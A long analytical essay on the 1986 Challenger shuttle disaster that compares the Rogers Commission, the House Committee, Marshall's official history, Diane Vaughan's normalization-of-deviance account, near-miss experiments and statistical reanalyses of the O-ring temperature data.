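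The second finding concerned the launch constraint that Mulloy had waived flight after flight. The Commission said that no system had forced every level of management to consider constraints and waivers. A written rule did require project offices to tell Level II about any constraint, but Marshall had not followed it and nobody above Marshall had noticed.

In its third finding, the Commission said that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems and solve them internally. Some of the best evidence came from Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy. He told investigators that there was a certain amount of "them" and "us" between the centers, and that Mulloy and Reinartz had not wanted to raise the matter with a Johnson official. He thought they should have told Aldrich, and said "we had always done it before".

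Aldrich complained partly about headquarters. Marshall had briefed headquarters on the seals in August 1985, but the information did not pass through Aldrich's office on the way up or back down. The money for new motor casings, which Marshall wanted for testing redesigned joints, also bypassed him. He said that if he had controlled that budget, he would have seen that something was going on that he ought to know about.

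The Commission's fourth and harshest finding was that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". This is a claim about motive, and there is less direct evidence for it than for the other three findings. Lund and Mason gave different accounts of how much Marshall's attitude had influenced them.

Thiokol had a commercial reason to please NASA. On 26 December 1985 the agency had announced bidding rules for a second supplier of booster motors, which threatened Thiokol's monopoly, and in January 1986 the company was negotiating its contract renewal. The Commission overlooked this, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in *Power to Explore*. But Thiokol's contract also carried a large penalty for a failed mission, which gave it a commercial reason to be cautious about launching.

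### The "silent safety program"

After many hours of testimony, the Commission realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none sat on the Mission Management Team. The Commission called its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program".

The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety, reliability and quality assurance throughout NASA, with a staff of 20. Two of them worked on these matters for the shuttle, one for a quarter of the working week and the other for a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, whose organisation developed the hardware he was supposed to check. His workforce shrank as the flight rate rose. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982 and apparently assumed that routine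 flights would need less safety work. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 lapsed in the same period.

NASA had also cut back on problem reporting. Until 1983, Level III had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to Level II, along with any trends. After that, it had to report only problems with hardware that projects shared or with the connections between their parts. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, proposed the change and later explained that he had wanted to streamline the system for the operational phase. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent its monthly list of open problems to many recipients but only one at Johnson, an engineer in the flight control division.

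This weakens the charge that Marshall was hiding problems. For almost three years, NASA's rules did not require Marshall to report most of its problems, although it was still supposed to report any that involved Criticality 1 parts.

The missing reports mattered because O-ring damage was becoming more common. Inspectors found damaged field-joint O-rings on one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, admitted that his office had the figures but had never put them together. If it had, he said, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

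The Commission's most telling example is a briefing Moore received in July 1985, after the primary ring in the nozzle joint of flight 51-B had failed. The project told him that raising the leak-check pressure to 200 psi would minimise or eliminate the erosion. Nobody told him that the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, or that NASA had already used it on four nozzle joints and found erosion in all four. The Commission did not think anyone had deliberately deceived him. But he left the review believing his staff had dealt with the problem, although the higher pressure was probably making it worse.

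A safety representative on the teleconference might have asked the question about temperature that Marshall's managers did not want to pursue, but could easily have had the wrong criticality rating for the field joint. Five weeks after the accident, Marshall's problem reports still listed the joint as Criticality 1R, as if it had a backup.

### A schedule beyond NASA's means

NASA had promoted the shuttle as routine and economical transport, but it could be economical only if it flew often. One early plan called for a mission every week. In 1985 the target was 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that the system was already straining at nine flights in 1985 and would probably not have managed the 15 planned for 1986.

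| Resource | Planned or required | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts in stock, spring 1986 | 50,000 items | 32,000 items |
| Orbiter logistics funding, October 1985 | $285.3 million | $202 million after cuts |
| Flights the two crew simulators could support | 15 in 1986, 24 a year by 1990 | 12 to 15 a year |

Workers replaced missing parts with ones taken from other orbiters. Challenger needed about 300 parts before its last flight, and 45 of them came from other orbiters. Each removal risked damaging both vehicles. Horace Lamberth, who directed shuttle engineering at Kennedy, thought the shortage would have brought the programme "to our knees" that spring. Crews were also running out of training time. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield expected that somebody would soon have to delay a launch because the crew was not ready.

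Some staff at Kennedy were working 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue and shift work were major factors in a serious incident involving the liquid oxygen supply less than five minutes before the planned lift-off of flight 61-C on 6 January 1986.

The schedule also interfered with the readiness review for Challenger. NASA held the Level I review on 15 January, while 61-C was still in orbit. Mulloy listed no anomalies for 61-C in his presentation that day. Inspectors did not finish examining its boosters until 19 January, when they reported erosion in a field joint and damage in both nozzle joints. 61-C's brakes had also suffered major damage. The manager responsible for them heard about the problem the day before Challenger's launch and did not learn its extent until two days after the accident. Challenger was due to land in Florida, where NASA had suspended landings because of earlier brake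 trouble.

The records show that the schedule wore people out and left too little time to learn from one flight before the next. They also show one case in which NASA put the schedule ahead of a safety improvement. The agency was preparing to carry Centaur, an upper stage full of volatile fuel, in the shuttle's cargo bay in May 1986. If it missed that date, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. In the rush, NASA did not approve certain safety modifications for the first two Centaurs. After the accident, it allocated more than $75 million for safety and operational improvements to them.

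No comparable document shows that anyone accepted the risk to Challenger's seals to stay on schedule. The Commission wrote only that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". Mulloy's remark about waiting until April suggests that he was thinking about delay, but he also had technical objections to a new temperature limit.

The Commission found no evidence for the popular story that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit for the President's State of the Union address. Everyone with a key role in the decision denied under oath that there had been outside pressure, though they would be expected to deny it even if there had been. But the rumour was that the crew would speak live during the address, and NASA did not schedule such links until at least 48 hours after a launch. The investigators questioned everyone who would have had to arrange a link, and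 none of them knew of such a plan.

### The recommendations and what NASA changed

The Presidential Commission made nine recommendations. The first was to change the joint, with an independent committee overseeing the work. Others dealt with landing safety, crew escape and maintenance. The Commission wanted the programme manager to control the shuttle's funding and all shuttle work at the centers, because project managers had felt more accountable to their own center than to the programme. It also wanted a safety office that was independent of the programmes and whose head reported directly to NASA's Administrator, and a flight rate that matched the agency's resources.

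On 13 June 1986 Reagan directed NASA to carry out the recommendations as soon as possible. That November the agency put a director at headquarters in charge of the whole shuttle programme, including its budget. The manager of shuttle projects at Marshall became a headquarters employee.

NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, a 1987 progress report, describes how the agency changed its launch decisions. Project managers and other offices, including the safety office, could propose a launch constraint, but only the programme director could approve, remove or waive one. Every flight readiness review had to cover the constraints for that mission. Project managers and contractors signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness at the review and confirmed it in writing at a second meeting a day before launch. Safety staff took part in both meetings, and NASA recorded the proceedings and published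 minutes. The flight commander or a representative attended the readiness review, and the head of flight crew operations had to certify that the crew had no unresolved issues with the mission or the hardware. Under these rules, Mulloy could not have lifted his own constraint, and the commander or a representative would have been present when the review discussed it.

NASA also took reliability and quality assurance out of the engineering organisations at Marshall and Kennedy. George Rodney came from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to head the new safety office. The agency expected its safety workforce to grow by about 24 per cent in 1987 and 35 per cent in 1988. It was also setting up a separate channel, modelled on one in civil aviation, for employees and contractors to report a hazard if they thought their managers were not responding properly.

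The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared these steps with the Commission's wording and found differences on six recommendations. For example, the Commission wanted a new safety panel to report to the programme manager, but NASA had it report to the head of safety. NASA said this made the panel more independent, which seems right.

One speaker at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives raised a problem that a change in reporting lines would not fix. The speaker worried that NASA still regarded the shuttle as routine transport and still talked about "so many flights per year".

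### The House Committee: the information was there

The House Committee on Science and Technology published *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* in October 1986, after holding ten hearings with 60 witnesses and getting access to the Rogers Commission's full database. The committee agreed with most of the Commission's findings, including that Marshall should have passed the concern about temperature up the chain of command. But it did not accept that poor communication was the underlying problem. It concluded that senior people at NASA and its contractors had for several years made poor technical decisions about a joint that was visibly getting worse. In its view, they had plenty of information but did not grasp how serious the problem was.

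Much of the evidence supports this. NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, and James Abrahamson, Moore's predecessor, both attended the Level I review in March 1984 that accepted some erosion. Mark then ordered a formal review of how the joints were sealed. Both men soon left the agency, headquarters stopped pressing for the review, and Marshall did not deliver its full answer until the briefing of August 1985. The Rogers Commission itself judged that briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. NASA instead kept flying and planned to introduce a better joint over 27 months. The committee noted that nobody had suggested grounding the fleet.

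The committee also thought that NASA's managers received too much information, with too little indication of what was important. If so, sending them more reports could make them miss a warning just as easily as it could help them notice one.

The committee went further than the Commission on the schedule. It said that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and that NASA had put schedule and cost ahead of safety when it failed to replace the joint in time. It also admitted that Congress had helped create the pressure, a point the Commission had not addressed because it did not consider budgets part of its job. But the committee inferred the motive from the outcome. Managers who thought the joint was safe would have kept flying during the redesign even without a demanding schedule.

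The committee's case is weakest on temperature. The August briefing did not cover how slowly the rubber sprang back in the cold, and Marshall had apparently told Thiokol to delete a sentence warning that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Headquarters therefore had enough information to question whether the shuttle should be flying at all, but not enough to see why 28 January was worse than other days.

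### Marshall's defence: managers who thought the joint was safe

Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring, who wrote Marshall's official history, defend the center's managers on different grounds. In *The Challenger Accident*, they argue that the Rogers Commission dismissed what the managers said about their own beliefs. In their account, the managers did not warn of danger because they had studied the joint and concluded that it was not hazardous. The managers had told their superiors about both the problem and that conclusion.

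Documents from before the accident also support this conclusion. That matters because an official history has an obvious reason to favor it, and this one relies partly on interviews from after the accident. Full-scale motors had fired on the ground without leaking. In 1985 Thiokol produced a computer model, ORING, which predicted that hot gas was unlikely to burn through a ring that had sealed. The model drew on earlier flights and tests, none of which had ended in disaster, so it was unlikely to predict one. Marshall's managers still found it reassuring. They were so relaxed about the joint that they delayed the test firing of an improved motor design by several months.

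Dunar and Waring concede that Marshall and Thiokol played down bad news as it moved up through the reviews, and attribute this to confidence rather than a cover-up. That is plausible, but the reviews existed so that people outside the project could check whether that confidence was justified, and they could not do that with a chart that left out the doubts. Confidence also does not explain why Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas, but not Aldrich, about Thiokol's concern. Houston's explanation, rivalry between the centers, fits better.

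Mulloy later moved closer to the House Committee's view. In a 1988 interview he said that if there had been a fatal error, it was the engineering judgement that NASA could accept the destroyed primary ring and damaged secondary ring on flight 51-B and keep flying.

The Commission believed that the launch would probably not have gone ahead if the warning had reached NASA's top managers. Reinartz doubted this, because by the time he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich, both Thiokol and Marshall supported launching. According to Dunar and Waring, nobody at Marshall, including Reinartz and Mulloy, knew that Thiokol's top managers were in the room in Utah or that they had overruled their engineers. Ben Powers, a motor engineer at Marshall, had told his boss that he backed Thiokol's original advice "100 percent", but his boss did not tell Hardy.

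Even so, Mulloy and Reinartz could have told Aldrich about Thiokol's first recommendation and McDonald's continuing objections. Thomas said he would have stopped the launch if he had known about them, but he said so only after seven people had died. Moore had heard in July 1985 that hot gas had reached a backup ring, and he kept approving flights.

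## Diane Vaughan's explanation: damage that came to be accepted as normal

Moore relied on engineers and managers who had already decided that damaged O-rings were an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about nine years studying how they came to that view and published her explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that they examined the damage after each flight, judged it by NASA's own procedures, and accepted a little more of it each time. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from expected performance as normal because no disaster has followed. She did not find that managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead anyway.

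### The hypothesis she gave up

Vaughan had written about corporate crime, and she took up the case because it looked like another example of misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Rogers Commission's report made it seem that "amoral, calculating managers" had acted recklessly. According to this "amoral calculator" hypothesis, managers knowingly break a safety rule because they expect to gain more than they lose.

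The hypothesis holds only if managers broke rules, so Vaughan compared the three most controversial apparent violations in the Commission's report with NASA's procedures. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she reports that the actions were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". Part of the confusion came from the word "waiver", which witnesses used for a formal NASA procedure but commissioners took to mean that managers had recklessly disregarded requirements.

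Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she had put off talking to NASA staff because she expected the disaster to distort their memories. She first spent years reading flight readiness documents and engineering drawings. Her two best tutors in the technology were Boisjoly and Leon Ray, the Marshall engineer who had objected to the joint in 1977. According to Aerossurance, she drew on 122,000 pages of NASA documents and 160 interviews conducted for the Commission, as well as her own interviews.

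Such records are good evidence of what people did and what reasons they gave each other, but weaker evidence of private doubts, which few people write on an official form. Marshall also seems to have broken at least one rule, since the Commission found that it had not told Level II about the launch constraint on the O-rings. But this lapse gives little support to the amoral calculator hypothesis, because Mulloy had helped to impose the constraint, which would be odd if he wanted to hide a danger.

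### How the limit moved

The process began with a signal of danger, when a booster came back with damage that its design did not allow. Engineers inspected the damage, worked out a probable cause and calculated how much more damage the part could take. Managers then officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. When it landed safely, they took the flight as confirmation that they had been right. The accepted damage became the baseline against which engineers judged the next damaged part.

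The original limit on O-ring erosion was zero. Thiokol calculated its limit of 0.090 inch only after several rings had burned. When a nozzle-joint ring lost almost twice that much, Mulloy explained that the limit did not cover rings that had failed to seal.

Vaughan argues that accepting the damage made sense to the people doing it, although it looks absurd now. In her chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006), she points out that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Unexpected damage was therefore ordinary, and the engineers' job was to understand and correct it. No test reproduced all the forces of a launch. The engineers treated calculations and laboratory results as approximations and the flight itself as the final test, so they took each safe landing as strong evidence of safety.

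The order in which the evidence arrived made it harder to interpret. Vaughan describes some signals as mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, and engineers thought they had solved the problem. After the erosion on the second shuttle flight, more than two years passed before inspectors found another damaged field-joint ring. She describes other signals as weak, because they arose in circumstances that seemed too unusual to recur, such as the severe cold spell before the blow-by on flight 51-C. By 1985 the signals had become routine, and erosion was so common that managers took it as a sign that the joint was working as predicted.

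### Why nobody stopped it

NASA had several layers of people who were supposed to notice if a small group of specialists talked itself into a mistake. Vaughan uses two further concepts to explain why they did not.

One part of Vaughan's explanation is the culture of production. NASA had inherited a strict engineering culture from the Apollo moon programme, but the White House and Congress gave it less money than its shuttle plans required. Over time, NASA's staff came to regard meeting deadlines, being efficient and following procedure as part of good work. In her view, both engineers and managers saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job.

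This claim is subtler than the charge that NASA put its schedule before safety. NASA did stop flying when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But it did not stop for a long investigation of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Because NASA had officially judged the risk to be low, it did not spend time and money on an investigation that might have proved that judgement wrong.

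Vaughan's other concept, structural secrecy, is that the way an organisation is structured can conceal how serious a problem is, even if nobody is hiding anything. Senior managers depended on the project groups for both the data and its interpretation. The project groups sincerely reported that the risk was acceptable, and the readiness reviews accepted that judgement. Safety staff were no better able to assess the risk, because they could not run their own tests and engineers brought them only the problems that engineers already considered serious.

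Vaughan disagrees here with the Rogers Commission, which blamed poor communication and the managers responsible for it. If she is right, a fuller chart at the Level I review might have changed little, because it would still have come with the specialists' assurance that the joint was safe. Her argument, like the House Committee's similar one, fits the August 1985 briefing well but is a poor fit for the missing temperature data.

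Vaughan does not think that any of the three elements would have been enough alone.

### A fatal decision within the rules

By the evening of 27 January 1986, most of the people on the teleconference had spent years treating O-ring damage as an acceptable risk. But Thiokol had never advised against a launch before, according to Aerossurance, and the participants had no procedure for handling such advice the night before one. Vaughan writes that they automatically ran the call like a formal readiness review, in which managers led and engineers had a secondary role.

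The conventions of those reviews worked against the engineers. Arguments had to be supported with numbers, and Boisjoly could not quantify the danger. Thiokol's charts contained data that the company had previously used to support launches, so Marshall's managers wanted to know why the same data now supported a delay, which would have been a good question at any ordinary review. On Vaughan's account, Mulloy was also following the rules as he understood them, not covering anything up, when he left the O-rings out of his call to Aldrich.

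But Vaughan herself notes one departure from normal practice, the reversed burden of proof that Lund described. Her claim that the decision followed the rules is therefore weaker on the standard of proof than on who spoke, who decided and who reported to whom.

If the rules helped to produce the decision, replacing the managers would not have solved much. Newcomers inherit the accepted baseline. Some never question it, and those who do often give way once colleagues explain the reasoning behind it. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, Vaughan gave a talk at NASA headquarters, where two administrators compared an engineer from each accident who had pressed hard for caution and then backed off when managers opposed him. The administrators asked her why NASA could not solve the problem by replacing such people. She tells the story to show that people trained to look for individual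 failings struggle to see how surroundings shape what individuals do.

More rules might not have helped either. A minimum joint temperature in the launch commit criteria would have kept Challenger on the ground whatever anyone believed, but somebody had to write that limit, and NASA writes limits for things it considers dangerous. Vaughan adds that new rules and offices make an organisation more complex, which creates new chances for error. She does not conclude that reform is pointless. She calls both shuttle accidents preventable because they took years to develop, and concedes that the changes after Challenger may have prevented mistakes that nobody will hear about.

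### Near misses in the laboratory

Vaughan's theory depends on people drawing comfort from events that should have worried them, and psychologists and management researchers have tested this in experiments. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure.

In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They gave the manager with the near miss about the same rating as the successful one, but rated the manager who failed significantly differently. Even the participants from NASA, who handled such risks at work, gave the manager credit for good luck.

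In the next experiments, participants made the choices themselves. They ran a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

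The gap between feeling and estimate matters because it can be rational to worry less after a safe flight. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a seal fails on one flight in 10 or on one flight in 100. Her estimate of the risk on the next flight is 5.5 per cent. After 24 safe flights, as many as the shuttle had made before Challenger's last, the probability that the one-in-10 figure is right falls to about 9 per cent and her estimate of the risk to about 1.8 per cent. Her reasoning is sound if the next flight resembles the previous ones. Challenger's last flight did not, because its joints were about 25 °F colder than on any earlier flight. Counting safe landings also ignores the damage to the rings, which was evidence of how near the seals had come to failing. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating in this way, and concluded that they instead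 had a vague sense of safety that did not come from calculation.

In later work on hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin again found that people took fewer precautions after a near miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. The title of their 2012 paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, indicates that the effect can also go the other way. According to an article on PreventionWeb, they draw a distinction between the two ways people may interpret a near miss, as evidence that the system is resilient or that it is vulnerable. The blackened grease from flight 51-C allowed both readings, since Thiokol's management found it acceptable and Boisjoly took it as a warning.

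These experiments isolate a cause, which no history of NASA can do. The two groups saw almost the same information, so the extra paragraph explains why they chose differently. But participants in a short task have no superiors, no contract to renew and no years of signed analyses behind them. The results therefore support the part of Vaughan's theory in which a safe landing makes people bolder, but cannot test the parts about the culture of production or structural secrecy.

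If reading a paragraph is enough to make people feel safer, the mistake may owe less to NASA's culture than Vaughan thinks. Tinsley has since written that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame when organisations fail to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute. The two explanations are compatible, because a common human bias does more damage where nobody has the time or standing to correct it.

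### The concept outside NASA

Researchers have applied Vaughan's concept to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and fire services. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases for *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* and found 147 records. They excluded papers that were irrelevant, unclear, unavailable or only about the shuttle disasters. Of the 33 that remained, 14 dealt with healthcare.

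They identified seven recurring components: risk normalization, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, and the response to early warnings. The cases include train drivers who changed how they interpreted signals to keep to the timetable, experienced pilots who grew used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than less experienced ones, and firefighters who skipped safety checks before entering damaged buildings.

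The review shows that many specialists find the idea useful, but it is a weak test of the idea because Sedlar and colleagues searched for the concept by name and so mostly found authors who had already adopted it. They classed 13 of the 33 papers as conceptual, meaning they offer arguments rather than new data, and for that reason did not use a formal tool to grade the quality of the studies.

The meaning of the term has also shifted. Sedlar and colleagues describe people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures and get away with it. That describes the firefighters but not Vaughan's engineers, who on her account followed procedure while the hardware deviated from its specification. A supervisor can catch a skipped check by comparing what people do with the manual, but the same comparison would have found little at Marshall. Evidence about shortcuts in hospitals is therefore less relevant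 to Challenger than the shared term suggests.

Sedlar and colleagues also discuss a 2013 study in which Dillon, Tinsley and two co-authors tracked the anomalies reported on shuttle missions. Reports declined in the periods before both accidents, and Dillon and colleagues suggested that staff had stopped reporting familiar problems. Reports would also decline if engineers had fixed some of the problems, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

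### Who is responsible?

Critics complain that if culture and structure caused the accident, nobody is to blame for it. The historian Alexander Brown describes a similar tension in *NASA Cultures*. Drawing on Peter Galison's work, he notes that accident investigators list many causes but also look for a single point of fault on which to base moral responsibility.

Vaughan replies that responsibility extends above the people on the teleconference. She holds political leaders responsible for giving NASA goals without the means to achieve them, and NASA's own leaders for the culture they created. She also insists that what matters is that organisations systematically produce mistakes, not that individuals make them.

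That answers part of the complaint. Explaining why a decision seemed reasonable does not make it blameless, and people can be at fault for not asking an obvious question even if they never meant to gamble. Individuals also had some room to act. McDonald worked for the same company under the same pressures, and he refused to sign the launch recommendation. His boss, Kilminster, signed it instead, according to Vice's *How mistakes were made*. McDonald later wrote that some people at NASA and Thiokol had been untruthful after the accident. If so, they deserve blame for that, but it does not prove that they foresaw the disaster.

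### The engineers who had not accepted the damage

Boisjoly warned of a catastrophe in July 1985, and Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, so neither had come to see the damage as normal. This is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's claim that engineers and managers together developed the belief that the joint was safe enough to fly.

Vaughan acknowledges that worried engineers wrote a series of memos before Challenger, and that on the eve of the launch they argued their case up to a point, then fell silent because management discouraged and intimidated them. Thiokol's advice that night also supports her explanation. Even in arguing for delay, the company proposed a minimum of 53 °F, which took the worst cold-weather damage so far as the baseline for what it could accept.

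Still, if engineers stopped talking because managers outranked them, their silence did not mean they agreed, and the launch went ahead partly because of who held power. The normalization of deviance describes NASA's and Thiokol's official position very well, but it is a less reliable description of what each engineer thought.

### Seeing it before the disaster

Anyone who knows that Challenger was lost can pick out the warnings. Vaughan tried to guard against hindsight by reconstructing what people knew at each point, but she still chose a case that had ended in disaster. NASA accepted many other anomalies that never destroyed a shuttle. If the joint had held, people might now describe the same sequence of inspection, analysis and acceptance as good engineering. To know how dangerous it is to accept anomalies this way, researchers would have to count the times it did no harm and the times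 people reversed course. Vaughan admits that researchers know less about the reversals.

Vaughan made one forecast. In the final chapter of her 1996 book, she warned that NASA was again short of money, that few of the senior people who had lived through Challenger remained, and that economy and production were once more priorities. Seven years later, NASA lost Columbia. She had named no part or date, so a review board could not have used her warning to decide which flight to stop. But a board can ask of any limit whether engineers set it only after the damage appeared, as they did for O-ring erosion.

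## A third explanation: data that were never properly analysed

On the eve of the launch, Boisjoly could not quantify the danger from the cold. Several statisticians have since argued that somebody could have done so, because the shuttle had flown 24 times and inspectors had examined the O-rings after every flight but one. On this view, the decision went wrong because nobody had put those results into a form that could settle the argument.

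### The flights that came back clean

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident supported this explanation with two plots. One shows only the seven flights with damaged field-joint O-rings, arranged by joint temperature. Flight 51-C, at 53 °F, had three incidents of damage, and 61-A, at 75 °F, had two. The five flights at temperatures between these had one each. The points form a rough U, and someone who saw only these seven flights would have little reason to blame the cold.

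The other plot adds the flights without damage, which makes the link between cold and damage easy to see. All four flights at 63 °F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66 °F or above. A plot of only the damaged flights can't show how often cold flights return undamaged.

The U shape in the plot of damaged flights depended heavily on one flight, 61-A. In *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students at the University of Waterloo, Cherry asks how people would have read the plot if 61-A had damaged one ring instead of two. The right-hand side of the U would have disappeared, leaving a flat line except for one bad flight in cold weather.

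If temperature had no effect on O-ring damage, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the damaged ones was about 0.4 per cent. This calculation leaves out STS-4, one of the Commission's twenty warm flights, because its boosters were lost at sea and nobody knows the state of its O-rings. That leaves 23 flights, seven of them damaged. There are 245,157 ways to pick seven flights from 23, all equally likely if temperature made no difference. The four coldest flights are included in 969 of these, since the other three can be picked from the remaining 19 flights in 969 ways.

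That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it was. The Commission drew its line between 63 and 66 °F after seeing the data, and put it where the contrast was sharpest. With the line just above 70 °F instead, six of the 14 cooler flights had damage, as did one of the nine warmer ones. By chance alone, at least six of the seven damaged flights would fall on the cooler side about 12 per cent of the time.

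The apparent link between cold and damage also depends on which joints are counted. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to a 1988 National Research Council report, lists damage by flight, including damage to nozzle joints on 1985 flights at 67, 70, 75 and 76 °F. Anyone who counted damage to all the joints together would have found a much weaker link with cold.

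Looking at the field joints separately made sense because the nozzle joint had a different and safer backup seal. Thiokol's engineers also had a physical reason to expect trouble in the cold, because they had measured how slowly the rubber sprang back. Those measurements make the counts more convincing.

### From a damaged ring to a lost shuttle

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley tried to estimate how likely the cold was to destroy a shuttle, which a link between cold and damage does not show by itself. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), they used only data that existed on the night before the launch. The boosters had six field joints between them, so 23 flights gave 138 joints, and the primary ring in each had either eroded or not. They fitted a logistic curve to these observations (Draper, *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, 1995). This S-shaped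 curve lets the probability of erosion rise as the temperature falls but keeps it between 0 and 1.

The National Research Council's committee fitted the same kind of curve and published the formula. For joints that had received the 200 psi leak check, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

where p is the probability that a joint's primary ring erodes and t is the joint temperature in °F. At 75 °F, p is about 1 per cent. At 53 °F it is about one in three, and at 31 °F, the temperature forecast for Challenger's launch, it is 95 per cent. The committee also tested whether the pressure of the leak check affected erosion in the field joints, and found no statistically significant effect once it had allowed for temperature.

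Erosion of a primary ring was not enough to destroy a shuttle, so the committee also had to work out what might follow. Hot gas got past eroded primary rings in about 29 per cent of cases. In two of the seven cases where this happened, again about 29 per cent, the secondary ring eroded too. Multiplying these figures by the 95 per cent chance that the primary ring erodes gives a chance of about 8 per cent that the secondary ring in any one joint also erodes.

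The last step is to estimate how often an eroded backup ring fails. There were no data for this, because none had failed before Challenger. If it fails one time in four, the chance of losing a given joint is about 2 per cent, and the chance of losing at least one of the six is about 11 per cent. Under the same assumption, the committee gave a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 12 per cent. It presented the whole calculation as an illustration of a method, which is fair because one of the four numbers is a guess.

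Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31 °F, and that it would have fallen to about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60 °F. Even at 60 °F, that is about one flight in fifty, and nobody had told the astronauts that launching on a mild day was so risky.

The weakest part of the analysis is its estimate for the launch temperature. The coldest earlier flight was at 53 °F, so any estimate for 31 °F assumes that the curve continues in the same way for another 22 degrees. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls this an "enormous extrapolation".

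The statistician Michael Lavine had raised the objection in 1991. According to Draper, Lavine showed that other curves fitted the flights about as well as the logistic one but gave different answers at 31 °F. He then assumed only that the joints were independent and that cold never made erosion less likely. With those assumptions, he could narrow the probability of erosion at 31 °F only to between 0.33 and 1. The lower figure reflects 51-C, on which two of the six field joints had eroded at 53 °F, since a colder flight should do no better.

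Draper compared six models to address the objection. He first treated them as equally plausible, then used the data from the 23 flights to calculate how plausible each one was.

| Assumption about erosion | Estimated chance of erosion per joint at 31 °F | Plausibility after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 90% | 29% |
| Probit curve (a similar S-shape) | 85% | 30% |
| Complementary log-log curve (a lopsided S-shape) | 97% | 28% |
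| Logistic curve, plus leak-check pressure | 88% | 6% |
| Logistic curve, plus the square of temperature | 54% | 6% |
| Temperature has no effect | 5% | 0.5% |

One of the six models Draper combined assumes that temperature had no effect, as some of the people involved in the launch decision had believed, and the flight data are strong evidence against it. The other five disagree about how likely erosion was at 31 °F, but each puts the chance above 50 per cent. Draper's combined 90 per cent interval for the chance of erosion ran from 0.33 to 1, wider than the 0.5 to 1 that Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley had reported. He calculated that the combined estimate contained about as much information as observing a single joint at 31 °F.

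Draper found that this much uncertainty strengthened the case against launching. For any level of risk that NASA could have accepted, allowing for doubt about the model made it more likely that the true risk exceeded that level. Lavine's objection therefore does little to justify launching, even though it is a good reason to distrust the 13 per cent figure.

All these analysts knew which part had failed and which variable to examine. NASA's engineers would have had to pick the O-rings and temperature out of many parts and possible causes, but they had already identified both as concerns by August 1985.

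### Did the engineers' charts hide the pattern?

Edward Tufte, a writer on the graphical display of data, blames the Thiokol engineers who prepared the charts for the teleconference. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997), he argues that they had reached the right conclusion but presented their evidence too badly to persuade anyone. They faxed 13 charts to NASA. The one headed as a history of O-ring temperatures listed four motors fired on the ground, two shuttle flights and the forecast for Challenger. It left out the other 22 flights, 92 per cent of the total.

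The two flights were 51-C and 61-A, the ones with blow-by in the field joints. Tufte points out that when one engineer objected that blow-by had occurred on both the hottest motor and the coldest, he was speaking of a sample of two. Lighthall (1991) went through the same 13 charts in *Launching the Space Shuttle Challenger* and counted only one that related temperature to O-ring damage.

Tufte then drew the chart he thought the engineers should have made. He gave each flight a damage score, weighted by severity, and plotted it against temperature on a scale that reached down to the launch forecast. Flight 51-C scored 11, and no other flight scored more than 4. The forecast of 26 to 29 °F lies far to the left of every earlier flight. Even 29 °F is 5.7 standard deviations below the average temperature of those flights. Tufte was confident that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing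 this chart.

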